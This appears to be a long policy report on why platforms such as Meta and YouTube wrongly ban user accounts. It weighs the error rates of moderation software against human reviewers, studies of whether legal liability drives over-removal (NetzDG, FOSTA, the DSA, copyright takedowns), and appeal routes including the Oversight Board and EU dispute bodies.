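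The software and the reviewers would also have to judge the same random sample of cases with the same information. A reviewer who had ten seconds and no view of the surrounding conversation might do much better with a minute and the full thread. The results should be separate for each language, because employees say the software struggles most outside English, and an average could hide that.

An average error rate also doesn't show how mistakes are distributed among users. Suppose each user posts 100 photos a year and ten strikes lead to a ban. If reviewers wrongly remove 1% of all photos at random, hardly anyone will reach ten strikes. Suppose software wrongly removes only 0.87% of all photos, but all its mistakes affect the one user in 20 whose ordinary photos resemble violations. Those users lose about 17 photos a year each, and nearly all of them reach ten strikes. The software therefore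 causes far more false bans than the reviewers, even though it makes 13% fewer mistakes.

This example is extreme, and human reviewers also repeat each other's mistakes when the instructions are bad. But Meta's figures are about enforcing content policies, so they don't measure whether the new tools ban fewer innocent people. To find out, Meta would have to test complete account decisions, including strikes, links to other accounts and signs of hacking.

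### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube ran something close to an experiment in spring 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its reviewers at home. The company explained in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that it could either limit its software to what the remaining reviewers could check or let it remove more videos unchecked. It chose to remove more, knowing that some of those videos would be innocent. It deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

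The figures below come from YouTube's own account and from Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
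| Removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 40,000 | 161,000 |

YouTube reinstated about 7 of every 1,000 removed videos in the first quarter and 14 in the second. The true number of mistakes was probably much higher in both quarters, because fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. The rise is good evidence that reviewers had been preventing mistakes, although YouTube also set the software to catch more when it removed the human check.

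YouTube also reported that in a normal quarter reviewers cleared millions of videos that its software had flagged, which may be more telling. If they cleared two million and removed six million, software that removed every flagged video without review would have been wrong a quarter of the time. This overstates the errors of a careful automated system, because a sensible company wouldn't let software act on its weakest flags, but it does show how much of the sorting people were doing.

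YouTube also protected accounts from the extra mistakes by generally giving no strike for a video that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident of a violation. A rule like this lets a platform remove doubtful posts quickly without letting them add up to a ban. In April 2020, York and McSherry urged platforms not to make the emergency arrangements permanent (*Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable*). Software has improved a great deal since then, so YouTube's error rates from 2020 are a poor guide to today's, but its rule on strikes would still work.

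### Software alone and software with reviewers

Tonneau and colleagues tested more recent software on Twitter posts from 2022. Three trained native speakers labelled each of 540,000 tweets in eight languages, and the researchers compared the results of several models with those labels. No model found most of the hateful tweets without flagging many harmless ones. GPT-5.1, a large language model from OpenAI, caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but only a small part of what it flagged was hateful.

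One reason is that only 0.29% of tweets were hate speech. To catch 80% of it with 90% of its flags correct, software could wrongly flag only about one harmless tweet in 3,900. The models had particular trouble with crude insults that didn't target a protected group and with people who quoted hate to discuss it. GPT-5.1 had no examples to learn from in this test. Newer models might do better, as might the same model if given a more detailed policy and the surrounding conversation.

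The classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. A platform can therefore use software to choose what people review, and leave the decisions to them. The researchers recommend this, with several independent reviewers for each case. Their own annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so human judgement doesn't remove all the errors.

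The study used the annotators' labels as the correct answers, so it couldn't test whether people are more accurate than software. But reviewers can be useful to a platform even if they are no more accurate than the software on average, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose software flags 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are innocent. Reviewers who judge for themselves clear 80 of the innocent accounts and mistakenly clear 45 of the 900 guilty ones. Including the 20 innocent accounts they failed to clear, they make 65 errors, compared with 100 for the software alone, and false bans fall from 100 to 20.

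That benefit shrinks if reviewers defer to the software, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Experiments have found it in pilots and doctors who worked with automated aids. If the reviewers in the example accept the software's verdict in half of all cases, they clear only 40 innocent users, and 60 false bans remain. Moderators who have a few seconds per case and see a high score on the screen seem likely to defer often. Tonneau and colleagues' work doesn't show how often, because their annotators labelled tweets for research rather than checking a platform's verdicts. A platform could measure this by adding accounts it knows to be innocent to the queue and counting how many the reviewers clear. It could also hide the score until the reviewer has decided.

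Reviewers who defer to the software can also make future versions worse. If Meta trains its next model on decisions in which people merely accepted the last model's output, the new model will learn the same mistakes.

Tonneau and colleagues also estimated the cost of more extensive human review. In their simulation, reviewers start with tweets that have both high scores and many early reactions. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, this prevented only about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% in English would cost about 1.3% of the company's yearly revenue, compared with a maximum fine of 10% under Britain's Online Safety Act. This assumes wages of $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices. For German, the cost would be about $21 million, compared with a maximum fine of €50 million under the law then in force. Covering all eight languages would cost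 7.9% of revenue.

The researchers conclude that companies can afford human review, but a company may still save money by doing less of it, because actual fines can be far below the maximum.

Reviewing bans would be cheaper than reviewing posts. Twitter users posted roughly 225,000 hateful tweets a day in the eight languages, and five months later the platform had suspended 8.4% of the users who posted them. That is at most about 19,000 suspensions for each day's tweets. Reviewing each suspension for ten minutes at $20 an hour would cost about $23 million a year, less than half a percent of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

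## Evidence on whether liability changes what platforms do

If liability causes false bans, false bans should become more common when a country makes platforms liable for more of what users do, and rarer when it reduces that liability. The ideal study would count false bans before and after such a change in the law and compare the difference with that in a country whose law stayed the same. None of the studies below did this. Nearly all measured what happened to posts, web pages or search results, and only the copyright research provides much evidence about accounts.

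### Complaints sent as a test

Researchers can test how cautious a company is by complaining about plainly lawful material. In 2003 Ahlert, Marsden and Yung posted parts of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, long out of copyright, with one internet provider in Britain and one in the United States, and asked both to take the pages down. According to Copyright Evidence's *Ahlert, Marsden and Yung (N.D.)*, a summary of the study, the British provider removed the text almost immediately. The American provider first asked for the formal statements that US copyright law requires, including one under penalty of perjury.

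The researchers attributed the difference to Europe's lack of a standard procedure for complaints. Either provider might have been liable for ignoring a genuine complaint, so the test mostly measures how much effort the law requires of the person complaining. It also covered only two providers, which is too few for a comparison of two legal systems.

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, ran a similar test in 2004 with a famous 19th-century political essay, and seven of ten Dutch providers removed it. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) includes both tests in a survey of research on wrongful removals. The Center cautions that most of these studies concern copyright, where data are easiest to get, and that many of the researchers had a particular interest in protecting free expression.

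Dara (2011), in *Intermediary Liability in India*, sent flawed complaints to seven well-known online services. New Indian rules made a service's immunity depend on acting within 36 hours of a complaint. Six removed the material. After Dara called two mild comments about student protests hateful and defamatory, a news site deleted both, including one he had written himself. A search engine dropped three gambling sites, each with more than 2,000 indexed pages, although he had not said what was wrong with any particular page.

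The service that refused was a shopping site. Dara had complained that a brand of nappies could give children rashes, and the site's lawyers called this frivolous and threatened him with legal action. He concludes that services save their legal effort for material that matters to them commercially. This fits the liability argument well, because a company makes money from a product listing but almost none from a reader's comment.

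The deadline seems to have mattered less. The search engine took seven days to act and the news site took 12, so both missed it by a wide margin. Dara also had no comparison group outside the rules, and some services may have removed the material only to avoid dealing with him further. All these tests involved web pages, links, comments or listings, not accounts. They also all began with a person complaining, whereas many false bans begin with software.

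In an experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, which the Stanford survey also describes, users paid a deposit to challenge a removal before an independent body, and the platform had to cover the deposit if the user won. The results suggest that such a scheme would discourage blanket removals and produce significantly more correct decisions. This supports the idea that companies respond to the cost of both wrongly removing content and wrongly leaving it up, though the experiment did not study a working platform.

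### Copyright complaints and copyright strikes

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, combined an audit of copyright complaints with confidential surveys and interviews. For the main audit, they and a team of graduate law researchers examined a random sample from 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's web search. They judged nearly 30% of the sampled requests questionable. In one of every 25, the material didn't match the work the sender claimed to own.

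These are errors by the people and software that send complaints. Estimating wrongful removals also requires knowing how many requests the company granted. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* puts the share Google granted at 97.5%. If that rate held for the sample, Google granted more than nine in ten of the questionable requests, even if every request it refused was questionable. Some of the questionable requests may still have been valid, and Google removed search results, not accounts.

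Google helped fund the research, though the researchers say the funding did not influence their methods or results. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* argues that the 30% figure can't describe copyright complaints in general, because most of the sampled complaints were sent to Google. That is a fair criticism of how the press reported the figure, but it doesn't affect the interviews.

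The interviews, with nearly three dozen online services and senders of complaints, are good evidence of why services remove material. Most services said they removed material in doubtful cases to avoid liability, and four granted every request. One service with a careful review board described each refusal as "betting the company". Its lawyers saw that, under the statute, infringement can be very expensive, while a false complaint costs the sender only the damage the victim can prove. Services with loyal communities and few complaints were more willing to refuse, partly because they depended on their users' goodwill.

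Urban and colleagues also found that most of the services they asked gave users a strike for each complaint, to comply with the American rule on repeat infringers, although a complaint is only an accusation. One provider had decided that the only safe reading of "repeat" was two, so it suspended posting rights after a second complaint. Most others required more complaints. One service that closed accounts after three strikes noticed that users typically ignored the first two and only contested them when they were about to lose the account.

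YouTube gave strikes for formal copyright complaints but not for matches found by Content ID, its own copyright software. A software match may be better evidence of copying than a stranger's complaint, so YouTube's strikes seem to have followed legal risk more closely than the strength of the evidence. Another possible reason for the difference is that many rights holders would rather earn advertising money from a matched video than see the channel closed.

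These interviews are the most direct evidence that liability can lead services to close people's accounts. The law required services to close some accounts but didn't define which ones, and at least one service closed accounts when it was unsure. But the interviews don't show how many innocent people lost an account this way, and they took place long before *Cox v. Sony* reduced the risk of liability in 2026.

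### Germany's NetzDG

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, took effect in January 2018 and is the most studied law of this kind. Large social networks had to delete obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and decide on most other reported posts within a week. They risked fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures but none for deleting lawful posts, which is the asymmetry in the liability argument.

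Echikson and Knodt (2018), in *Germany’s NetzDG*, looked at the first six months and found that the law had not led to a policy of "take down, ask later". Later figures for YouTube, which come from the Bundesregierung's *Praktischer Regulierungseffekt des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's reply to a parliamentary question, point the same way:

| Half-year | Items reported to YouTube under NetzDG | Share YouTube removed | Share of those removals based on NetzDG itself |
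|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2018 | 214,827 | 27% | 27.7% |
| Second half of 2018 | 250,957 | 22% | 23.6% |
| First half of 2019 | 304,425 | 23% | 17.5% |
| Second half of 2019 | 277,478 | 26% | 5.2% |
| First half of 2020 | 388,824 | 23% | 3.8% |
| Second half of 2020 | 323,792 | 23% | 2.5% |

A company that deleted whatever might get it fined would not have rejected about three quarters of the complaints. The last column shows that by 2020 YouTube made almost all its removals under its own rules. This could mean that the law hardly mattered, or that YouTube had tightened its rules because of NetzDG. The figures would look the same either way, because some platforms check a reported post against their own rules first and turn to German law only if the post passes. Echikson and Knodt suspect that Facebook preferred its own standards because removals under them carried less legal risk.

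German researchers also disagreed about the effect. An evaluation for the justice ministry concluded that, without a full review of the content, the fear of systematic over-removal was mere speculation. In 2021, Marc Liesching, a law professor, found signs of over-removal but concluded that the law had probably had no significant direct effect. Both of his findings could be right if companies were deleting too much under their own rules for reasons other than the law.

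For *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), The Future of Free Speech, an American think tank that campaigns for free speech, collected about 1.3 million comments from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden in the summer of 2023. About 43,500 of the comments disappeared within two weeks, and legal experts judged whether these deleted comments had been lawful.

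| Country and platform | Comments deleted | Share of deleted comments that were lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% |

The think tank suggests that NetzDG may explain why the share of deleted comments that were lawful was highest in Germany, but the evidence for this is weak. The researchers couldn't tell whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. They also counted spam as lawful, so if a page owner deleted only spam, 100% of the deleted comments would count as lawful. Illegal comments are rare everywhere, so almost any way of deleting comments will mostly remove lawful ones.

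Comparisons between countries also give little evidence that NetzDG changed what platforms delete. In Sweden, which had no such law, 94.6% of deleted comments were lawful. Denmark had no such law either, and an earlier study by some of the same organisations found that 98.9% of deleted comments on five Danish media pages were lawful, the same share as on YouTube in Germany. On Facebook, Germans lost comments half as often as the French. None of the German studies measured account bans.

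### Craigslist after FOSTA

In March 2018, Congress passed FOSTA, which created an exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking. It was responding to cases like that of M. A., a 13-year-old girl who disappeared for 270 days. Her mother found her photo in an escort advertisement on the website Backpage (Abelson, Ledeen and colleagues, *You Can't Say That on the Internet*, 2021).

Within days of the vote, the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its personals section in the United States. It told users that keeping the section open would risk liability for their misuse of it and endanger its other services. The timing and the company's explanation make this one of the clearest examples of legal risk changing what a website does. Most people who placed personal ads had nothing to do with trafficking, but the ads were free, so Craigslist lost little by dropping them all.

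But Craigslist closed a whole service rather than individual accounts, and it didn't accuse any particular user of anything. Its decision shows that a company may give up an activity when the risk is large and vague, which is weaker than showing that it would lower the threshold at which its software bans people. Backpage closed at about the same time, but FOSTA can't have been the direct cause, because federal agents seized the site a few days before the president signed the law.

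### The DSA and other recent laws

Research on the DSA has so far described what platforms do without isolating the law's effect. AlgoSoc's *Trading nuance for scale* (2025) summarises Charis Papaevangelou and Fabio Votta's study of more than 400 million statements of reasons. Platforms applied over 99% of their decisions across the whole European Economic Area. If national speech laws were behind most decisions, many more would presumably apply only in certain countries. Automated decisions were also faster and covered more countries, but the researchers could not say whether the DSA had caused platforms to automate more.

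A company that feared liability should also remove illegal posts quickly. According to *Audit of takedown delays across social media* (2025), most platforms typically take a couple of weeks, by which time removing a post hardly reduces its spread. This counts against the simple argument that fear of liability changes what platforms do. It is less of a problem for a version that considers the details of the law, because the DSA doesn't make platforms liable for posts they don't know about.

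*Between accusations of censorship and platform power* (2026), an essay from the Berlin research institute HIIG, rejects the charge that the DSA is a censorship law. It nevertheless says that a legal framework that consistently punishes platforms more for missing illegal content than for wrongful removals gives them an incentive to be too cautious. The essay argues for this effect rather than measuring it, but it comes from people with no interest in discrediting the law.

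The best recent evidence that a law can make a platform automate its decisions comes from outside Europe. Meta reports that a few countries require it to restrict large amounts of content automatically, even when the content follows Meta's own rules. Its restrictions under local law fell from 84.6 million in the second half of 2024 to 35 million in the first half of 2025, mainly because it automatically blocked less in Indonesia. These figures count blocked content, not accounts. When Meta blocks a post only because of local law, the user has not broken Meta's rules, so the block should not add a strike to the user's account.

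It is too early to judge the American TAKE IT DOWN Act, whose deadline for removing images has applied only since May 2026.

### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on speech and began using its automated systems more selectively. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company had since cut its weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. In most categories, people saw forbidden content about as often as before. They saw violent and graphic content on Facebook more often, which Meta attributed to its effort to make fewer mistakes.

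American liability law did not change in a way that could explain the drop in Meta's mistakes. Section 230 remained in force, and Congress did not relax the law on child abuse material. If Meta could choose to avoid three quarters of its mistakes, the law had not made those mistakes unavoidable.

Meta calculated the 75% figure itself, however, and did not publish the number of mistakes at the start. The figure also measures the fall in the number of mistakes, not in the share of removals that were wrong. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts a week, 200 of them wrongly, and later removes 250, 50 of them wrongly. The number of mistakes has fallen by 75%, but one removal in five is still wrong.

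The change also fits one part of the liability argument. Meta relaxed enforcement mostly for lawful speech, where missing a violation carries almost no legal risk, and kept focusing on severe violations and illegal activity such as drug dealing. Fear of liability might therefore explain mistaken enforcement in the areas Meta did not relax, even if it doesn't explain the mistakes Meta tried to reduce.

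Meta's figure covers enforcement in general, and the trend for bans may have been different. In June 2025, when mistakes were supposedly falling, Meta admitted that it had wrongly banned some Facebook Groups, and many users were complaining that it had falsely accused them of child exploitation.

Another change from that period did affect accounts. Meta followed an Oversight Board recommendation and let more users erase a first minor strike by completing a short course on the rule they had broken. No law required the scheme, which removed more than two million strikes. Nearly half of the users who answered a question about it said they hadn't known the rule.

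### Six other explanations

A very large platform will ban many innocent people even if its software is accurate, and no change in the law could prevent that. YouTube removed more than seven million channels from July to September 2025, according to *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026). If 99% of those removals were correct, more than 70,000 were still wrong.

False bans cost a company so little that it has reason to save on labour costs by employing few reviewers, even if nobody can sue it. It will save most where each reviewer serves few users, as in languages with few speakers, and on users who pay nothing.

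Platforms such as Facebook and Instagram depend on advertising, and an advertiser can leave in an afternoon, much faster than the years a lawsuit takes. Few companies want their logo next to nudity or cruelty, and none wants it near child abuse, so platforms would ban accounts strictly for such content even if no law required it.

Officials can put political pressure on a company without going to court, by threatening hearings, new laws or bad publicity. *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a report by the staff of the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee, gives an example from December 2022, before the DSA's duties applied. European Commission officials asked several platforms why an American documentary about vaccines was still available, and YouTube replied that it had removed the film.

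Criminals can open and hijack accounts faster than people can review them, and every hour of delay may cost victims money. Because honest users sometimes act in ways that look like fraud, a platform has to accept some false bans to stay usable, regardless of the law.

*Software faults.* A bug can ban people without anybody having chosen to be strict. The company neither wants such bans nor benefits from them.

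Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Rules with the most false bans | Countries with the most | When they should rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Child abuse, copyright, minimum age | Those with heavy penalties | After new laws, lawsuits and verdicts |
| Scale | Whichever rules lead to the most bans | Those with the most users | Gradually, as the platform grows |
| Labour cost | Rules that take time or context to apply | Those with small languages | After cuts in staff |
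| Advertisers | Nudity, hate, violence, child abuse | The richest advertising markets | After boycotts and scandals |
| Political pressure | Rules on politics and public health | Those whose governments press hardest | After elections and official threats |
| Fraud prevention | Fake accounts, hijacking, spam | Those where fraudsters are most active | During waves of attacks |
| Software faults | Any | All at once | Suddenly, until someone fixes the fault |

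### Which rules

Fraud prevention and scale explain false bans best, judged by the number of accounts restored. Meta restored roughly 5.5 million Facebook and Instagram accounts in the EU after appeals in the first half of 2025, and 63% of them had fallen under Account Integrity, where liability is weak. Some of these cases may have begun with a violation of another kind.

On Instagram, appeals against Account Integrity bans succeeded less often than appeals against other bans. This could be because legal fear lowered the threshold for banning accounts over serious offences, or because those rules needed more human judgement than Meta was paying for. The figures don't separate child exploitation bans from the rest, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

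Complaints about bans for child exploitation fit the liability argument, but they fit the advertising explanation equally well. They may also be over-represented in news coverage, because someone falsely called a child abuser has a much stronger reason to contact a reporter than someone falsely called a spammer.

American copyright law explicitly ties a platform's protection from liability to closing accounts, yet copyright seems to play little part in the best-known false bans of 2025 and 2026. This is some evidence against the argument that liability leads to false bans. One reason may be that the law also sets out a procedure for contesting complaints, and that platforms such as YouTube usually give several strikes before closing an account. If so, the details of a law affect false bans as much as the size of its penalties does.

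### Which countries

The prediction that countries with greater liability have more false bans is the hardest to test, because no platform has published comparable rates by country. Many of the documented false bans happened in the United States, which gives platforms unusually broad immunity. That doesn't fit the theory that libel and other civil claims lead to false bans, but American criminal law on child abuse material is strict, and American reporters have also looked for cases more actively.

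Meta's figures on restored posts in the EU allow a slightly better comparison. The highest restoration rates, for Danish on Instagram and Maltese on Facebook, were about four times the lowest, although the DSA applies to every EU language. National laws hardly differ enough to explain gaps this wide, so software quality and the number of reviewers are more likely causes. Lower spending on small languages can't be the whole explanation, since Slovenian, with about two million speakers, had the lowest rate on Facebook.

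Companies under the same law also behave differently. Bluesky and Yahoo have the same duty as Meta to report child abuse material, and both have had people check nearly all such cases, though Bluesky has far fewer to review. The law therefore allows human review, and Meta's size and costs better explain any lack of it.

### Which dates

YouTube's wrongful removals rose in spring 2020, when it had fewer reviewers and stricter software but faced no new liability law. This is the best evidence for the view that staffing matters.

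The verdicts of 2026 came too late to explain the false bans of 2025. Pending lawsuits could still explain them, since New Mexico had sued Meta in December 2023 and a company that expects a trial may become cautious well before a jury decides. But some lawsuit over children's safety was pending against Meta in almost any month of the past few years, so this explanation is vaguer about when false bans should occur.

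The timing of staff cuts doesn't always match the rise in restrictions either. Meta's large layoffs came near the end of the half-year in which Repro Uncensored recorded a steep rise, so they can't explain most of it. Meta's earlier replacement of reviewers with AI might explain most of the rise.

Political pressure as an explanation best fits Meta's policy change in January 2025, which came between Donald Trump's election victory and his return to office. But that change, like the vaccine film, mainly concerned posts rather than accounts. Software faults clearly explain sudden clusters such as Discord's bans over grids, but a fault fixed within a few weeks can't explain why half of the appeals against some Instagram bans succeed over six months.

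### What companies have written and said about their motives

Internal documents can reveal motives that statistics can't. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed documents from TikTok, including a summary of the 2024 changes to its worldwide rules. On its lawyers' advice, TikTok described the changes as "mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act (DSA)". They included restrictions on "marginalizing speech" and on media presented out of context. In 2023 emails, Google staff wrote that companies had no real choice about joining the European Commission's supposedly voluntary groups on disinformation.

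The committee's staff regard the DSA as foreign censorship and selected the documents to make that case. Even so, the TikTok summary is good evidence that a law with large fines led a company to forbid more. The summary concerns what users may post, and a ban that correctly applies a stricter rule is not a false ban. But a stricter rule could lead to more false bans indirectly, since software that has to recognise "coded statements" will make more mistakes than software that looks for known files. Complying with the DSA also protects users in some ways, such as by giving them reasons for decisions and hearing their appeals.

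The lawyers and managers whom Urban and colleagues interviewed described the same caution in copyright cases, where it affected accounts as well as posts. Craigslist gave its reason publicly. These sources are strong evidence that legal risk influences companies' decisions. They don't show whether a platform lowered its threshold for banning suspected child abusers, or stopped having people check such bans, because it feared a lawsuit. A record of the meeting where staff set that threshold would be much better evidence.

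## Appeals, courts and regulators

A user who is falsely banned first has to ask the company to lift the ban. Meta's notice to Cambree Buschmann, the high school senior it accused of sexually exploiting a minor, included the sentence "You cannot request another review of this decision." CBS News reported that neither she nor her mother could get a person at the company to respond.

### An appeal that lasted minutes

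On 24 September 2026 Meta closed three accounts belonging to Jasmine Ault of Toronto. One was a 20-year-old Facebook account she hadn't posted on for years, and another was an Instagram account for her dog. Meta told her only that the Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules", according to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). She requested a review, and a chatbot told her it had been unsuccessful. She paid for a verified account, which Meta says includes help from human agents, but reached nobody. She told CBC News that Meta had closed her case within minutes and ruled out another appeal, according to TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman’s ‘digital memories’*.

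Ault suspects that someone tried to hack her account. She found a record of suspicious logins from shortly before the ban, and Meta had linked her phone number to a person in India. Nobody has confirmed her theory. When The Canadian Press asked about the case, Meta only pointed to a blog post about its support tools, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026). If she is right, Meta's login records contain the evidence that would clear her, and a review that took minutes probably didn't include a search of them.

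Meta's support tools include an AI assistant that, according to Meta, usually responds in under five seconds and can reset a password, explain why Meta removed a post and show the user's options for appeal. Meta does not list lifting a ban among its tasks, so the assistant appears to give banned users information about appeals rather than decide them.

Journalists often get further. After The New York Times asked about several banned users in July 2026, Meta restored some of their accounts, including two that hackers had taken over before the bans. Hijacking isn't always the owner's fault. Meta had recently admitted to a simple security flaw that affected accounts including a dormant one Barack Obama had used as president, according to El HuffPost's *La IA de Meta borró miles de cuentas por error*. Press inquiries can also fail. When AARP, the American organisation for older people, contacted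 Meta about a reader's suspended account, Meta asked for her details and did nothing more before the article appeared.

A reporter's question probably works because it reaches an employee who can review the evidence and lift the ban, but few banned users can get a newspaper interested.

### The Oversight Board's decision of June 2026

The journalist in the Oversight Board's first case about a ban had the same problem when she needed Meta to close an account. She succeeded only because she knew people who worked there.

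Meta chose the case and sent the Board five of the user's posts. Two showed a bullseye over the journalist's face. In a third, the user called her a "whore" and accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure. Of the two posts that did not involve her, one used an anti-gay slur against politicians. The other showed a couple who appeared to be having oral sex on public transport, and the user claimed they belonged to a religious minority and called for them to be deported.

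Meta removed those last two posts soon after they appeared, but it did not review the bullseyes until the journalist complained to her contacts. Even then, Meta removed only the insult after its first internal review. It found the threats in a second review and closed the account. The journalist told the Oversight Board that the man had also stalked her offline and that his followers had sent her many threats. She had taken security measures that restricted her work and private life.

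The Board judged Meta's decision by the test that international human rights law applies to limits on free expression, which is whether a measure is necessary and proportionate. It found the threats credible, not figurative, and saw no public interest in leaving them up. The man was not a political leader whom the public had a special need to hear, and he had kept breaking the rules despite warnings and ten restrictions. The Board concluded that a permanent ban was the least intrusive way to keep the journalist safe.

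The Board was much more critical of how Meta reached that decision. Anyone without contacts at the company would have had no recourse against the threats. The delay was also unfair to the man who made them, since earlier penalties might have given him a chance to change his behaviour. The Board found Meta's public rules on bans contradictory, and it warned that the factors Meta's staff consider, such as "user behavior and recent activity", are so broad that two reviewers could reach opposite decisions on the same facts. It also suggested that Instagram add a read-only penalty, during which a user can log in but not post.

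The more than 750 public comments persuaded the Board that the problem went well beyond this case. Some commenters said they had been unable to appeal at all, and others that Meta had banned them for interacting with posts it allowed on its own platform. The Board responded with principles for the whole industry:

- Publish the rules on bans, including how many strikes lead to one and which violations lead to one immediately.
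- Tell banned users which rule they broke, what part software played and whether a government had asked for the review or the ban. Let them see this record after they lose the account.
- Let users argue their appeals in writing, and don't run an appeal through the same automated process that produced the ban.
- Publish the number of bans by region and language, and report separately those for a single violation, with the rule behind each.
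- Share information with other platforms about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.

The Board asks only that platforms prioritize "edge cases" for human review, which may not help the users who need it most. If a platform uses the software's scores to pick the edge cases, a person will see the posts with borderline scores. In the invented example of the make-up artist, her photo of a latex cut scored 0.97, so it would not have counted as an edge case.

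Neither of the account cases the Board announced in 2026 tests an automated ban, because Meta's specialists closed the account in the June case and a human reviewer judged the Iron Guard profile. Banned users also cannot bring their own cases. Board member McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many for legitimate reasons, and that the Board still has no mandate to hear appeals about them.

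### What Meta accepted

The June case was a pilot, and the Board made no formal recommendations, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. Meta's usual 60-day deadline for answering recommendations, which would have fallen in early August 2026, therefore didn't apply. Meta welcomed the decision, pointed out that the Board had upheld the ban and promised an update after reviewing the Board's suggestions, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. It doesn't appear to have published a point-by-point answer since.

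Meta has accepted one of the principles in Europe, under pressure from a regulator. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made binding a set of promises from Meta about Facebook and Instagram. Users in the EU will be able to explain in their own words why they think a decision was wrong and attach up to three files, according to Origo's *Nagy változás jön a Facebookon és az Instagramon* (2026). Meta has until the end of March 2027 to introduce this, almost three years after the Commission opened its investigation in April 2024.

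Three days later Canada's privacy commissioner announced a weaker agreement. After 60 complaints from people who had lost their accounts, Meta signed a letter promising "reasonable efforts" to help users recover hacked or suspended accounts, according to CityNews' *Facebook owner signs undertaking with Canada privacy czar for easier account recovery* (2026). Meta has also made it easier to appeal a suspension and will ask for less information. If it breaks its promises, the commissioner can reopen the investigation.

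### Reasons and appeals in the European Union

Ault would have had more rights if she lived in the EU. When a platform suspends or closes an account, Article 17 of the DSA requires it to tell the user what facts it relied on, which rule it says the user broke, whether software found the violation or made the decision, and how to contest it. A notice saying only "Doesn't follow our rules" would not be enough. The article has an exception for deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, so that platforms don't have to write to every spammer. A user whom software wrongly flags as a spammer may therefore get no explanation, at least until someone notices the mistake.

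Under Article 20, users have at least six months to appeal to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these appeals, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". The Act does not require a person to review an account before the platform closes it.

It is also unclear how much a person must do on appeal. If one employee oversees software that rejects thousands of appeals a day, the company could argue that this is supervision. A court might well disagree, because the same sentence requires more than automation alone. Meta could have a person spend ten minutes on every appeal for a small share of its revenue. It received about 15.7 million appeals against EU bans in the first half of 2025. At $20 an hour, reviewing them this way would have cost about $52 million, or roughly 0.06% of its worldwide revenue for those months.

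In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain their appeals or submit evidence, according to tv3.lt's *„Facebook“ ir „Instagram“ supaprastins pranešimų ir skundų teikimą ES*. According to Meta, half of the appeals against Instagram bans on grounds other than Account Integrity succeeded in the first half of 2025. New evidence from users could explain those successes even if the bans were justified when they were made. But if the Commission's finding also applied to bans, most of those users could have supplied very little beyond proof of identity, which makes it more likely that the original evidence never justified the ban.

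The November promises also make it easier to report other people. Users had needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the form for illegal content, and Meta must cut this to two. It must also drop messages that suggest consulting a lawyer first, and people who report fraud won't have to give a legal explanation. Complaints will probably increase a lot, including unfounded ones. Meta's liability may not rise in proportion, because a short complaint with no explanation will often be too vague to give Meta knowledge of illegal content under the DSA.

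### Dispute bodies outside the platform

If the platform rejects the appeal, Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The user pays little or nothing, and if the platform loses, it pays the body's fees. The body should normally decide within 90 days, but its decisions are not binding.

The largest numbers come from Appeals Centre Europe, which received about 43,000 complaints between October 2025 and September 2026. In cases where it could judge the content, it agreed with Instagram 25% of the time and with Facebook 33% of the time, according to ID.nl's *Fraude melden op Facebook en Instagram*. These figures are more informative than a total would be because they exclude cases the Centre decided by default, but like other reversal rates, they depend on who complains.

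The system has hardly worked for bans, because Meta rarely sends the Centre the content it needs to judge them. The Centre can then rule for the user by default, but Meta does not have to reopen the account.

To discourage platforms from ignoring private dispute bodies, lawmakers could require a platform to reopen an account if it sends no evidence within a fixed time. The rule would need changes for cases of suspected child abuse material, because the platform may not lawfully send the file to a private dispute body. It could still send the login history, the account's earlier violations and a statement from an employee who had viewed the file. If it could not find such an employee, it would have to say so.

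### Privacy law and two national courts

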